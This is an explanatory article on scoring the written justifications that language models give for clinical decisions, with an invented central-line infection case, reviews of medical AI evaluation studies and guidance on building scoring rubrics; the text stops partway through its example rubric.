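# Scoring the justifications that language models give for clinical decisions: logical consistency, guideline adherence, timeline accuracy and relevance

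## What do accuracy, precision and recall measure, and what do they leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and writes replies to what users give it. Researchers and some hospitals now give these models patients' records and ask clinical questions, such as what the diagnosis is, which treatment a guideline recommends, or whether the patient meets the written criteria for a condition. The model usually returns an answer and a few sentences supporting it. Most studies grade only the answer, which is fairly simple because a grader can compare it with an expert's and count the matches. The supporting sentences are harder to grade.

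*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example from Stanford. The tool used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to read the notes from 5,299 surgical cases. For each patient, the model returned whether the surgical site had become infected (yes or no), the type of infection, and a brief explanation.

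### The decision, the justification and the reasoning trace

The chart is the patient's record, including dated notes, results and orders. The decision is the part of the model's output that a grader can mark right or wrong, such as a diagnosis or "criteria met". The justification is the text the model gives readers to support its decision. Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the decision. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes how developers now train some models to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

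A model's reasoning trace may run to pages and include diagnoses that the model later drops, while the justification on a clinician's screen may be three sentences long. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a paper on decision support for hospital inpatients, clinical raters had to consider both the reasoning, which their instructions called the "internal thought process", and the final answer, called the "user-facing response". The word "internal" may mislead, because neither text necessarily reflects what produced the decision. Whether a text does so is a separate property called faithfulness.

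In practice, the boundary between reasoning and justification depends partly on the prompt. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model from late 2025, classified infections in 70 invented cases. One prompt requested a yes or no with a brief justification. Another required the model to summarise the findings and list the criteria met and not met before classifying the case. The summary and lists come before the decision and are also written for a reader, so they serve as both reasoning and justification.

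### Counting right and wrong decisions

Graders mark a decision by comparing it with a reference standard, meaning an expert's decision, which is slow and expensive to get. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against a hospital's infection preventionists, the staff who track infections that patients acquire in care. The study covered 40 patients, and the preventionists reported spending 75 minutes on an average case.

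Suppose that a model reads 200 charts and decides for each one whether the patient has a certain infection. Experts find the infection in 40 of them. The figures are invented:

| | Experts: infection | Experts: no infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 36 found | 12 false alarms | 48 |
| Model: no | 4 missed | 148 correctly ruled out | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The three usual measures are different fractions of this table:

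- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (36 + 148) / 200 = 92%.
- Precision is the share of the model's "yes" decisions that are right: 36 / 48 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found: 36 / 40 = 90%.

Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They also report specificity, the share of patients without the infection whom the model classified correctly. Here it is 148 / 160, or 92.5%.

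Accuracy alone can mislead. A model that answered "no" for every chart would be 80% accurate here but miss every case. Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the example model read 2,000 charts containing the same 40 cases, with the same false alarm rate, it would still find 36 of them but raise 147 false alarms. Its accuracy would stay at about 92%, but its precision would fall to about 20%.

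The Stanford tool is an extreme case of this. Miranti and colleagues report that it flagged all 146 patients who had a surgical site infection (100% recall), but also 1,576 who didn't (8.48% precision). Its accuracy works out at about 70%. The tool may still be useful for screening, since staff would have 1,722 patients to review instead of 5,299, but a hospital would need a much better one to make the final decision.

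These measures are useful, and a hospital should want all of them, but they only count decisions. If someone read the justifications behind the 36 correct "yes" decisions and found that 9 rested on wrong facts, such as a test result from another date or a symptom the patient never had, accuracy, precision and recall would stay the same. But the model would have found only 27 of the 40 cases for a sound reason, which is 67.5%, well below its recall of 90%. The justifications for the 148 patients it correctly ruled out could have the same kind of faults.

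These measures can also count a defensible decision as an error. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues judged some of GPT-4's wrong decisions to be clinically reasonable. In one of them, the model treated a temperature of 37.8°C with a fast heart rate as a sign of fever, but the surveillance rule sets the threshold above 38.0°C. A clinician might well accept the model's interpretation.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, warn that question-and-answer tests can let unsafe reasoning go undetected. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, provide some direct evidence that accuracy can miss differences in how models reach their answers: two models with accuracies of 75.8% and 75.4% departed from the guideline's steps by clearly different amounts (41.2 and 32.4 on a scale where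 lower is better). Studies that read justifications may read only some of them. Alzyood and colleagues analysed the rationales from only the 26 cases that their model had misclassified, which is a sensible way to explain errors but cannot reveal correct decisions made for bad reasons.

### One patient and two justifications

A central line is a tube, ending in or near the heart or in one of the great vessels, that staff use to give fluids or drugs, draw blood or monitor the circulation. Bacteria can enter the blood along the line. *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), the current rulebook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimates that about 18,100 central-line bloodstream infections occur in US acute care hospitals each year.

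In an invented example, a patient enters hospital on 1 March and a doctor places a central line on 3 March. On 8 March, with the line still in, the patient has a fever, and blood drawn that day grows *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infection. The chart shows no other source of the infection. Is this a central-line bloodstream infection?

For surveillance, which means counting infections in the same way everywhere, the answer depends on a written rule. Leaving aside a few exclusions, none of which applies here, the CDC text requires the following for an organism like this one:

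- A laboratory identifies a recognised pathogen in at least one blood sample.
- The organism is not related to an infection at another site in the body.
- A central line has been in place for more than two consecutive calendar days, and it is still there on the date of the infection or was there the day before.

It is easy to miscount the days. For a line placed during the stay, the day of placement is Day 1, and the line becomes eligible on Day 3. The infection date is the day staff drew the first positive blood sample. Fever is not required for a recognised pathogen, but it can matter for a common commensal, an organism that often gets into samples by contamination. For a commensal, the rule requires two matching cultures and, in an adult, a sign such as fever, chills or low blood pressure.

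A separate chapter, CDC's *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAI) for NHSN Surveillance* (2026), covers whether the patient brought the infection into the hospital. An infection counts as healthcare-associated if its date falls on or after the third calendar day of the stay.

This patient meets the rule's criteria. The positive sample is from hospital day 8. The line reached Day 3 on 5 March and Day 6 on 8 March. The organism qualifies, and nothing else explains it.

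Now suppose that two models read the chart and both return "criteria met". Justification A reads:

> The patient entered hospital on 1 March and the central line went in on 3 March. On 8 March, the line's sixth day, the patient had a fever and a blood culture grew *Staphylococcus aureus*. The chart shows no other source of infection.

Justification B reads:

> The central line went in on 7 March. On 8 March the patient had a fever and a blood culture grew *Staphylococcus aureus*, with no other source of infection. The patient has diabetes and had a cough last autumn.

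Both decisions are correct, and both would go into the "found" cell of the table. But a line placed on 7 March would be only on Day 2 when staff drew the blood, so under the rule, the facts in B lead to "criteria not met". The model behind B reached the right decision because it had the wrong date for the line and did not count the days, and these two mistakes cancelled out.

The day count can change how an infection is classified. *Spot the BSI* (McMeen, 2026), a CDC training session, includes a practice case about a dialysis patient with a genuine bloodstream infection and a two-week-old catheter. Staff first used the catheter in hospital on day 1 of the stay, and the infection dates from day 2. It does not count as a central-line infection, only because the line was not yet eligible. McMeen also reminds trainees that clinical impression does not override the surveillance criteria.

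### Four qualities of a justification

Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models*, faced the same problem in clinical trials, where committees of experts decide whether a patient's death had a cardiovascular cause. They had GPT-4 make that decision and write out its reasons. Since accuracy, precision and recall gave them no insight into those reasons, they scored the text on six criteria. Two of the six were clarity and the inclusion of specific clinical detail. The other four can be defined as follows, with the faults of justification B as examples:

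- Logical consistency means that the statements do not contradict one another and that together they support the decision; in B, a line on its second day does not support "criteria met".
- Guideline adherence means that the justification applies the right written criteria and applies them correctly; B contains no check that the line had been in place for more than two days.
- Timeline accuracy means that events carry the right dates, order and intervals, as the chart shows them; B dates the line four days too late.
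- Relevance means that the justification cites the facts that bear on the decision and leaves out those that do not; neither diabetes nor last autumn's cough has any place in this rule.

These qualities overlap. Correcting the date in B to 3 March would fix both the timeline and the logic, because its facts would again support the decision. B would still leave out the day count and include an irrelevant mention of diabetes.

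Definitions also vary between studies, which can change a score. Sivarajkumar and colleagues describe logical consistency only as the absence of contradictions. B might pass that narrower test, because no two of its sentences contradict each other and the problem appears only when a reader applies the rule. They describe relevance as "Correct use of diagnostic criteria/autopsy findings", which is close to what guideline adherence means here. Two studies can therefore both report relevance scores but measure different things.

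### Who relies on the justification

A preventionist who receives justification A can open the chart at 3 March and 8 March, confirm the line and the culture, look for another source, and sign off. A preventionist who receives B will find that the line was inserted on a different day, and has to start again or may reject a correct decision.

In the United States, this kind of checking matters legally for software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the Food and Drug Administration's criteria for deciding whether such software falls outside its regulation of medical devices. One is that the software should let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation, and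 a justification that contains a wrong date is a poor basis for that review.

Auditors may read it too. Medicare requires hospitals to report central-line infections to CDC, and it checks the reports from selected hospitals. CMS's *Central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI) Validation Template* for the 2027 programme year requires each selected hospital to list its positive blood cultures from intensive care and mark which patients had central lines. Under CDC's *CLABSI 2025 MRAT Instructions*, chart reviewers record any central line present on the day of the culture or the day before, then apply the infection criteria afresh. If a hospital had copied the date from B into its own file, a correctly reported infection would look like a reporting error.

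Suppose the next patient really did have a line placed on 7 March and a positive culture on 8 March. A model that skips the day count, as in B, would again return "criteria met", but the decision would be wrong. Alzyood and colleagues saw a similar error in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In one case, staff had removed the line three days before bacteria appeared in the blood, too early for the infection to count as a central-line infection. With the stepwise prompt, the model described the sequence of events but still classified the case as a central-line infection. A stricter prompt that forced an explicit check of each rule removed the error.

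## How often does a correct decision come with a faulty justification?

Most studies don't show directly how often this happens. Many, like the one by Alzyood and colleagues, cover only the justifications for wrong decisions. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave 100 medical exam questions to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and analysed its reasoning only for the seven it got wrong. Other studies report a single error rate for the justifications of right and wrong decisions together. Two studies did allow a separate count for correct decisions. The justification was faulty for 35.5% of them in one study and for between 5% and 8% in the other.

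### Two direct counts

The higher figure comes from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. Jin, Chen and colleagues tested it on 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (2024). They prompted it to describe the image, then state the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step to an answer. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up.

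For each question, one physician from the relevant specialty then checked the three parts of the rationale against the journal's official explanation. Of the correct answers, 35.5% (about 60 of 169) had a flaw in at least one part. GPT-4V most often misread the image (27.2%). Flaws in reasoning (12.4%) and medical knowledge (8.9%) were less common. A model that reads only text can't misread an image, so the last two figures are more relevant to written charts. Between 12.4% and 21.3% of the correct answers had at least one of these two flaws, depending on how often both occurred in the same answer.

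Some of these flaws matter more than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without properly ruling out a similar-looking condition, a more serious flaw for a clinician who has to choose between the two. The number of flaws found also depends on the grader. Jin and colleagues found that physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws, so those who scored lower may have missed some.

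The lower figure comes from a study of predictions. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, tested how well models predict whether patients will die in hospital or return within 30 days. Five clinicians then reviewed explanations for 100 cases, 25 from each of four settings: deaths and readmissions, each predicted either from structured data such as test results or from discharge summaries. The explanations came from whichever language model had predicted best in that setting. The clinicians scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and ticked any faults on a checklist. Converted from percentages to cases, the checklist results were:

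| Fault in the explanation | Correct predictions (39) | False alarms (60) | Missed cases (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that contradict the record or are not in it | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Key information left out | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flawed logic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too much or too little confidence | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Of the 39 correct predictions, 2 or 3 had a faulty explanation; the exact number is unclear because one explanation can have several faults. With so few cases, 3 out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The clinicians also knew each patient's outcome, so they may have been more lenient when a prediction was right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flawed logic is typical of missed cases, but their sample contained only one missed case.

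The clinicians' scores did not follow predictive performance either. They gave their lowest average for accuracy and safety, 2.80 out of 5, to explanations of readmissions predicted from discharge summaries. Yet the best model on that task, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, would rank a patient who was readmitted as higher risk than one who was not about 88% of the time. The clinicians gave their highest average, 4.30, to explanations of deaths predicted from discharge summaries. Doctors write those summaries after the outcome, so the text can reveal it even though the team removed words such as "expired".

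The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a fault, so the gap between them does not show that models improved.

### GPT-4 on real oncology notes

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) examined reasoning errors more closely in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*. They used GPT-4-32k, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts long inputs. For each question about a patient's note, the model had to reason step by step before answering, so the text they graded was both its reasoning trace and its justification.

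Two annotators began with 150 responses. In each, they looked for the first step that departed from clinically valid reasoning, and they grouped these faults into types until 25 responses in a row produced no new type. They then applied the scheme to 600 responses, from 15 questions about each of 40 notes on patients with breast or pancreatic cancer. The questions asked only for information from the note.

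For the harder second stage, the team used notes on 24 prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, removed the doctors' assessments and plans, and added questions that required analysis or a treatment recommendation. This produced 822 more responses. The annotators agreed closely in both stages (kappa of 0.85 to 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The scheme has three tiers. At Tier 1, annotators decide whether the model picked out the wrong information (a comprehension error) or drew the wrong conclusion from the information (a reasoning error). Tier 2 divides these errors into four groups, and Tier 3 divides them into nine specific faults.

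This invented note illustrates them. A surgeon removed a man's prostate in 2021. His PSA, a blood marker that should be close to zero after this operation, has since risen to 0.6 on two tests. A bone scan in 2021 was clear, and nobody has repeated it. The note still contains "no evidence of disease" from a 2022 visit. The question is whether the cancer has come back, and the PSA results indicate that it has.

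| Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Contextual incoherence | Misunderstanding the question | A description of the operation |
| | | Redundancy | Every PSA result since 2021, when two would do |
| | | Hallucination | A biopsy result that is not in the note |
| | Semantic drift | (no subtypes) | Advice about diet |
| Reasoning | False association | Factual error | "No, the PSA is only 0.06" |
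| | | Anchoring bias | "No, the bone scan was clear", giving the scan too much weight |
| | | Chart context error | "No", quoting the phrase from 2022 as today's finding |
| | Missing steps | Confirmation bias | "Yes, but it has not spread", citing the scan without checking its date |
| | | Premature closure | "Yes", from one PSA result, without the second that confirms it |
| | | Stark omission | "No", with no mention of the PSA |

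GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of its responses. Reasoning errors accounted for 85.4% of these, or 19.7% of all responses. Kenaston and colleagues name confirmation bias and anchoring bias as the most common types, but this varied with the task. In the first 600 responses, confirmation bias made up 25.2% of errors, followed by factual errors (21.9%) and chart context errors (20.2%), while anchoring was below 10%. Anchoring was most common when GPT-4 had to recommend something.

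The names of these biases come from psychology, and readers can infer too much from them. In people, confirmation bias means favouring evidence for something they already believe. The annotators instead checked whether the model had failed to verify that a piece of information was appropriate for the answer. That failure is useful to record, but it does not show that GPT-4 was favouring something it already believed.

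To see whether these errors matter for patients, the team had two blinded clinicians rate 487 of the recommendations from 1 (inaccurate and possibly harmful) to 5 (acceptable in practice). The clinicians also compared each one with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored markedly lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and stark omission were the errors most closely linked to the lowest ratings.

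Some of this link is unsurprising, because an annotator who reads a wrong recommendation will usually find a wrong step leading to it. The paper doesn't report how many of the correct recommendations rested on faulty reasoning, which would be a stronger test. Its closest figure is for premature closure, which the team defines as reaching an appropriate answer without sufficient evidence. Premature closure made up less than 10% of errors in the first 600 responses, but other faults can also lead to a right answer. In the confirmation bias example from the invented note, the conclusion that the cancer is back is correct. So the study is good evidence that GPT-4's reasoning often failed on real notes and that the failures went with worse advice, but it doesn't show how often scoring only accuracy would have missed them.

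### Right diagnosis, incomplete alternatives

A justification for a diagnosis should usually explain why the patient doesn't have a different condition. Doctors call the list of plausible conditions the differential diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published case vignettes. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and management.

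Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

That second figure means the models' lists were usually imperfect, but a list could fail and still be mostly right. The questions asked models to select every option that applied, and a model "failed" unless it chose all the correct options and no wrong ones. A model that judged nine out of ten options correctly would still fail. Average accuracy across all questions was between 0.81 and 0.90, and accuracy on the differential was only about 8 percentage points lower than on choosing tests.

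Rao and colleagues also propose a combined score, PrIME-LLM, which they argue reveals differences that accuracy obscures. They plot a model's accuracy in five domains as a pentagon and divide its area by that of the pentagon for perfect accuracy. Area grows with the square of length, so a model with the same accuracy *a* in every domain scores *a*². Accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. This squaring accounts for much of the wider spread between models, and the new score ranks them almost exactly as accuracy does (a rank correlation of 0.98).

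The study has other limits as evidence about justifications. Medical students marked the selected answers, but nobody graded the written reasons for them. The team also left optional reasoning settings off. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) quotes Susana Manso García, a general practitioner, who points out that the vignettes are public and may have been in the models' training data.

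Graders who read the text itself can rate it more favourably. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, reviewers judged the handling of alternatives strong in 83% of outputs, incomplete in 15% and seriously deficient in 1.6%. This standard was easier to meet, because the model could earn the top rating by correctly agreeing with the clinician's list.

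### What newer models get wrong

The error rates of GPT-4V and GPT-4-32k, both from 2023, are a poor guide to later models, because models' written reasoning improved quickly. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Two physicians scored the 80 responses with R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a clinician documents diagnostic reasoning. The model got a perfect score on 78. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 got 47 perfect scores, attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) 28 and trainee doctors 16. Doctors' written reasoning is often incomplete too, so a flawed justification from a model isn't necessarily worse than a doctor's.

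By 2026, researchers were finding good reasoning alongside wrong or incomplete answers. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented blood cancer cases. The models had to request each test result before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Yet a language model that scored 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of these models on R-IDEA rated 91.1% of them at or above the threshold for high-quality reasoning.

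The main explanation is that the models requested too little information. In the last of three rounds, they requested only 25.7% of what was available, often leaving out the genetic results that determine treatment. The grader judged each trace against the information the model had at the time, so a model could reason well from too little evidence and still get a high score. Only 8.8% of traces contained an error, but the team did not count incomplete workups or missed key findings as errors because other parts of the test covered them. A clinician reading one of these traces might find nothing wrong unless they also checked which tests were missing.

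*PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks inside patient-record systems, also found mostly omissions. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at clinical reasoning, their approach was usually broadly correct but left out a specific element, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

These newer results suggest that obvious reasoning errors have become less common and that missing information is now the bigger problem. They can't be used to update the 35.5% figure for GPT-4V, though, because Braitsch and colleagues do not separate the errors behind correct diagnoses from those behind wrong ones.

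### Sound reasoning with a decision marked wrong

A mismatch between decision and justification can also result from faulty marking. One of DeepSeek R1's seven errors in the exam study concerned porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blistering in sunlight. The correct answer in the key was phlebotomy (removing blood), but the model chose low-dose hydroxychloroquine because the patient's iron level was normal. Moëll and colleagues agree with the key, since phlebotomy can work even with normal iron, but they describe hydroxychloroquine as an "alternative first line treatment", so the model's answer was not a serious error.

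Incorrect predictions of risk are especially likely to have sound justifications. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, clinicians found no fault in the explanations for at least 33 of the 60 false alarms. Some of those patients may have been at high risk and recovered anyway, so a doctor who made the same prediction would not necessarily have reasoned badly.

Treatment decisions raise a similar problem because experts can disagree about them. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a study of stroke treatment, most errors about whether to remove a clot mechanically were clinically reasonable but differed from what the doctors had done. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive standard is hard to set for their blood cancer cases, partly because treatment differs between the United States and Europe. The records can also be unsound. *Evaluating DeepSeek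 in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* excluded 3 of its 50 cases as flawed before scoring diagnoses.

### Does a faulty justification matter if the decision is right?

Someone could object that patients benefit from a correct decision even when its justification is faulty. Doctors accept this argument elsewhere, since they prescribe some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. If a model is right more often than a specialist, rejecting it because its explanations are flawed could lead to avoidable deaths.

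This argument is strong when the test is large, the patients resemble those the model will be used on, and nobody relies on the explanations. A tool that only counts infections for a national total might meet these conditions. But tests are often small, and a small test can easily miss a fault that affects only rare cases. Suppose a model ignores the rule about how long a central line has been in place, and this changes the answer for 2% of patients. A test on 50 patients has about a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98 to the power of 50). Someone who read the justifications could still notice the missing day count in cases where the decision was right.

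The justification can also change what a doctor decides. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, the format of the model's advice had a large effect. Compared with physicians who had no advice, those who saw the model's standard output were 5.0 percentage points more accurate and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. Testing the model's decisions alone would not measure the physician's diagnosis, which is the outcome that matters in this setting.

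The clinician also has to act before knowing whether the decision is right, and checking the justification is one of the few ways to find out. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, all 17 explanations that contradicted the record or included facts not in it belonged to false alarms. A reader who checked the facts and rejected those predictions would have avoided 17 of the 60 false alarms without losing any correct predictions. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the clinicians who found these errors already knew the outcomes.

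## How is a scoring rubric for justifications built?

A rubric is a written scoring scheme that lists the qualities raters should judge and defines each score, so that two people who read the same justification are more likely to score it the same way. Its developers have to choose the qualities, define the scores and decide how much text each score covers. Then they train raters, check that the raters agree, and test whether the scores measure the intended qualities.

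No published study appears to use exactly the criteria of logical consistency, guideline adherence, timeline accuracy and relevance. Sivarajkumar and colleagues come closest, since their six criteria for cardiovascular deaths include all four. In *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet on 50 published cases, using a rubric that covers logic, relevance and guideline adherence but not the timeline.

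### Choosing the qualities

One way to choose the qualities a rubric scores is to start from complaints. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of notes that AI tools write from consultations, grouped clinicians' comments into themes and sorted the themes by what a grader would need to judge them. A grader could judge some from the note, the transcript and the material the tool had used. Others needed outside expertise, such as knowledge of billing codes, and some were complaints about the software.

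The four qualities here can be sorted the same way. A grader can spot two contradictory sentences by reading the justification alone, but needs the chart to score timeline accuracy, the written rule to score guideline adherence, and both to score relevance. Scoring logical consistency can also require the rule, as it does for justification B in the central-line example.

Complaints are often too vague to score. Users of the note-writing tools complained about "misplacement", meaning content in the wrong section. The team split this into content that is missing from the correct section and content that appears in both the correct and the wrong section. "The timeline is confusing" could similarly be split into whether each date matches the chart, whether the events are in order, and whether the intervals are right.

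Many rubrics don't score each quality separately. Zhu and colleagues used one score for "Reasoning and Completeness", so a logical explanation that leaves out a key fact could score the same as an illogical one that includes everything. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of second opinions from models, has eight criteria, but it scores completeness and relevance together and counts wrong dates under factual accuracy. It applies all eight criteria separately to the reasoning and to the conclusions, so good reasoning can score well even when the conclusion is poor.

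*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a stricter rule that each criterion must describe one expected or prohibited behaviour. Seven specialist physicians wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence behind them, and two more settled disputes.

Developers can also use a rubric made for doctors. Revised-IDEA, the 10-point scale that Brodeur and colleagues used on o1-preview, gives up to 4 points for summarising the patient's problem, 2 for the differential diagnosis, 2 for explaining the leading diagnosis and 2 for explaining the alternatives. It suits a doctor's admission note, but it has no separate score for dates or guidelines, and 4 of its 10 points concern alternative diagnoses, which a justification for "criteria met" may not need to discuss.

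### Writing the anchors

An anchor is the description or example that fixes what a score means. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, trained a small model to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital and to write out the evidence for each outcome. Two clinicians then rated its rationales, and those of three other methods, on consistency, correctness and helpfulness. The anchors for consistency and correctness were, in short:

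| Score | Consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully consistent with the prediction, with no contradictions | Medically accurate throughout |
| 4 | Minor inconsistencies, but coherent overall | Minor inaccuracies, but clinically valid |
| 3 | Some inconsistencies that make it partly unreliable | Some errors that could mislead a clinician |
| 2 | Significant inconsistencies that make it hard to trust | Several errors that greatly reduce its credibility |
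| 1 | Fundamentally contradicts the prediction | Largely or entirely wrong |

These are better than bare numbers, but words like "minor" and "significant" still rely heavily on the rater's judgment. One clinician might call a date that is off by a day a minor error, while another might disagree, knowing that the extra day makes the line eligible.

Anchors leave less to judgement when they describe something a rater can count. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes PDSQI-9, an instrument for scoring summaries that models write from patients' notes. In PDSQI-9, a summary scores 3 for thoroughness if it has one pertinent omission and 1 if it has more than one. A pertinent omission is defined as missing information that could directly affect decisions about the patient's care.

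It also helps to include examples of what earns a high or low score. *CP-Env* (2025), which tests models in a simulated hospital, gives a consultation 10 points for logic if its steps connect. Its example is a doctor who asks about difficulty swallowing, orders a test of the oesophagus, diagnoses an injury there and prescribes a drug to protect the lining. A consultation that goes from the same question to an unrelated diagnosis, with no test, earns 0.

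Some anchors describe the wrong quality. *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations* includes a score for "logical rigour", but the top three levels describe the accuracy of the information, and only the bottom two refer to logic. An answer with correct facts and a bad argument could therefore fit the description of a 5.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) presents a rubric that nobody has yet tested for reliability. It scores chronology as 1 for events out of sequence, 3 for minor sequencing errors, and 5 for the correct order with explicit time references. Justification B gives events in the right order with explicit dates, so it could score 5 even though one date is wrong. The rater would have to catch that error under factual accuracy. Anchors for timeline accuracy should therefore cover dates and intervals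 as well as order.

### Choosing the scale and the unit

Cui and colleagues score each aspect of reasoning from 0 to 2. *CLExEval* (2026) uses five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models*, a study of infection control, uses ten. More levels let raters record finer differences but also give them more room to disagree. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, two raters gave the same score only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, but came within one level of each other 63% to 88% of the time.

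The levels should not overlap. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* used ranges such as 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3, so a score of 1 could belong to either of two levels.

Some qualities are better scored with a yes-or-no question than on a scale. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* graded 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote to justify insurance coverage of a drug. Reviewers recorded whether each letter contained a false statement and scored its reasoning on four levels from "illogical" to "strong".

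Developers also have to choose how much text each score covers. Jang and colleagues gave the whole rationale one score per quality. This is quick, but a score of 2 doesn't show where in the rationale the fault is.

Another option is to check each factual claim separately. Justification B contains six: the line went in on 7 March, the patient had a fever, the culture grew *Staphylococcus aureus*, there was no other source of infection, the patient has diabetes, and the patient had a cough last autumn. If only the first is false, B scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. Without the diabetes and the cough, it would score 3 out of 4, or 75%, so adding irrelevant facts raises the score. This method also can't detect that B leaves out the count of days, because it checks only the claims that are present.

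A checklist can catch omissions, as long as someone has written down what the justification should contain. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers 823 patient encounters, uses a separate checklist for every case. Clinicians, or in some cases a language model, read the case and write a set of criteria, each with a weight for its clinical importance. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all of them. These checklists score notes, but the method would work for justifications. An invented one for the central-line patient might look like this:

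| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the line to 3 March | 3 | Yes | No |
| Shows that the line had been in for more than two days on 8 March | 3 | Yes | No |
| Names the organism in the blood culture | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Rules out another source of infection | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out unrelated conditions | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | 13 | 100% | 46% |

A related design uses an expert's reasoning as the checklist. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions for which experts wrote out their reasoning step by step. Its scoring method, LLM-w-Ref (also called LLM-w-Rationale), has a language model check which of the expert's steps appear in the answer. The score is the share of steps covered, so an answer with six of eight steps would get 75%.

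Coverage can give too little credit to a model that reaches the answer by a different but valid route, and too much to one that mentions a step but gets it wrong. The same review describes ExpertLongBench, a test of long expert documents in nine fields. Models addressed more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on a measure that also counted whether the content was correct.

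### Scoring justifications A and B

The following rubric is also invented, with levels 2 and 4 left for cases in between:

| Quality | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | No contradictions, and the stated facts support the decision | A gap or small contradiction, but the decision still follows | The stated facts point to a different decision |
| Guideline adherence | Applies every necessary criterion correctly | Uses the right rule but leaves a criterion unchecked | Uses the wrong rule or misapplies a criterion |
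| Timeline accuracy | Dates, order and intervals all match the chart | An error that could not change the decision | An error that could change the decision |
| Relevance | Includes the facts that matter and no others | Adds facts that clearly don't matter | Consists mostly of facts that don't matter |

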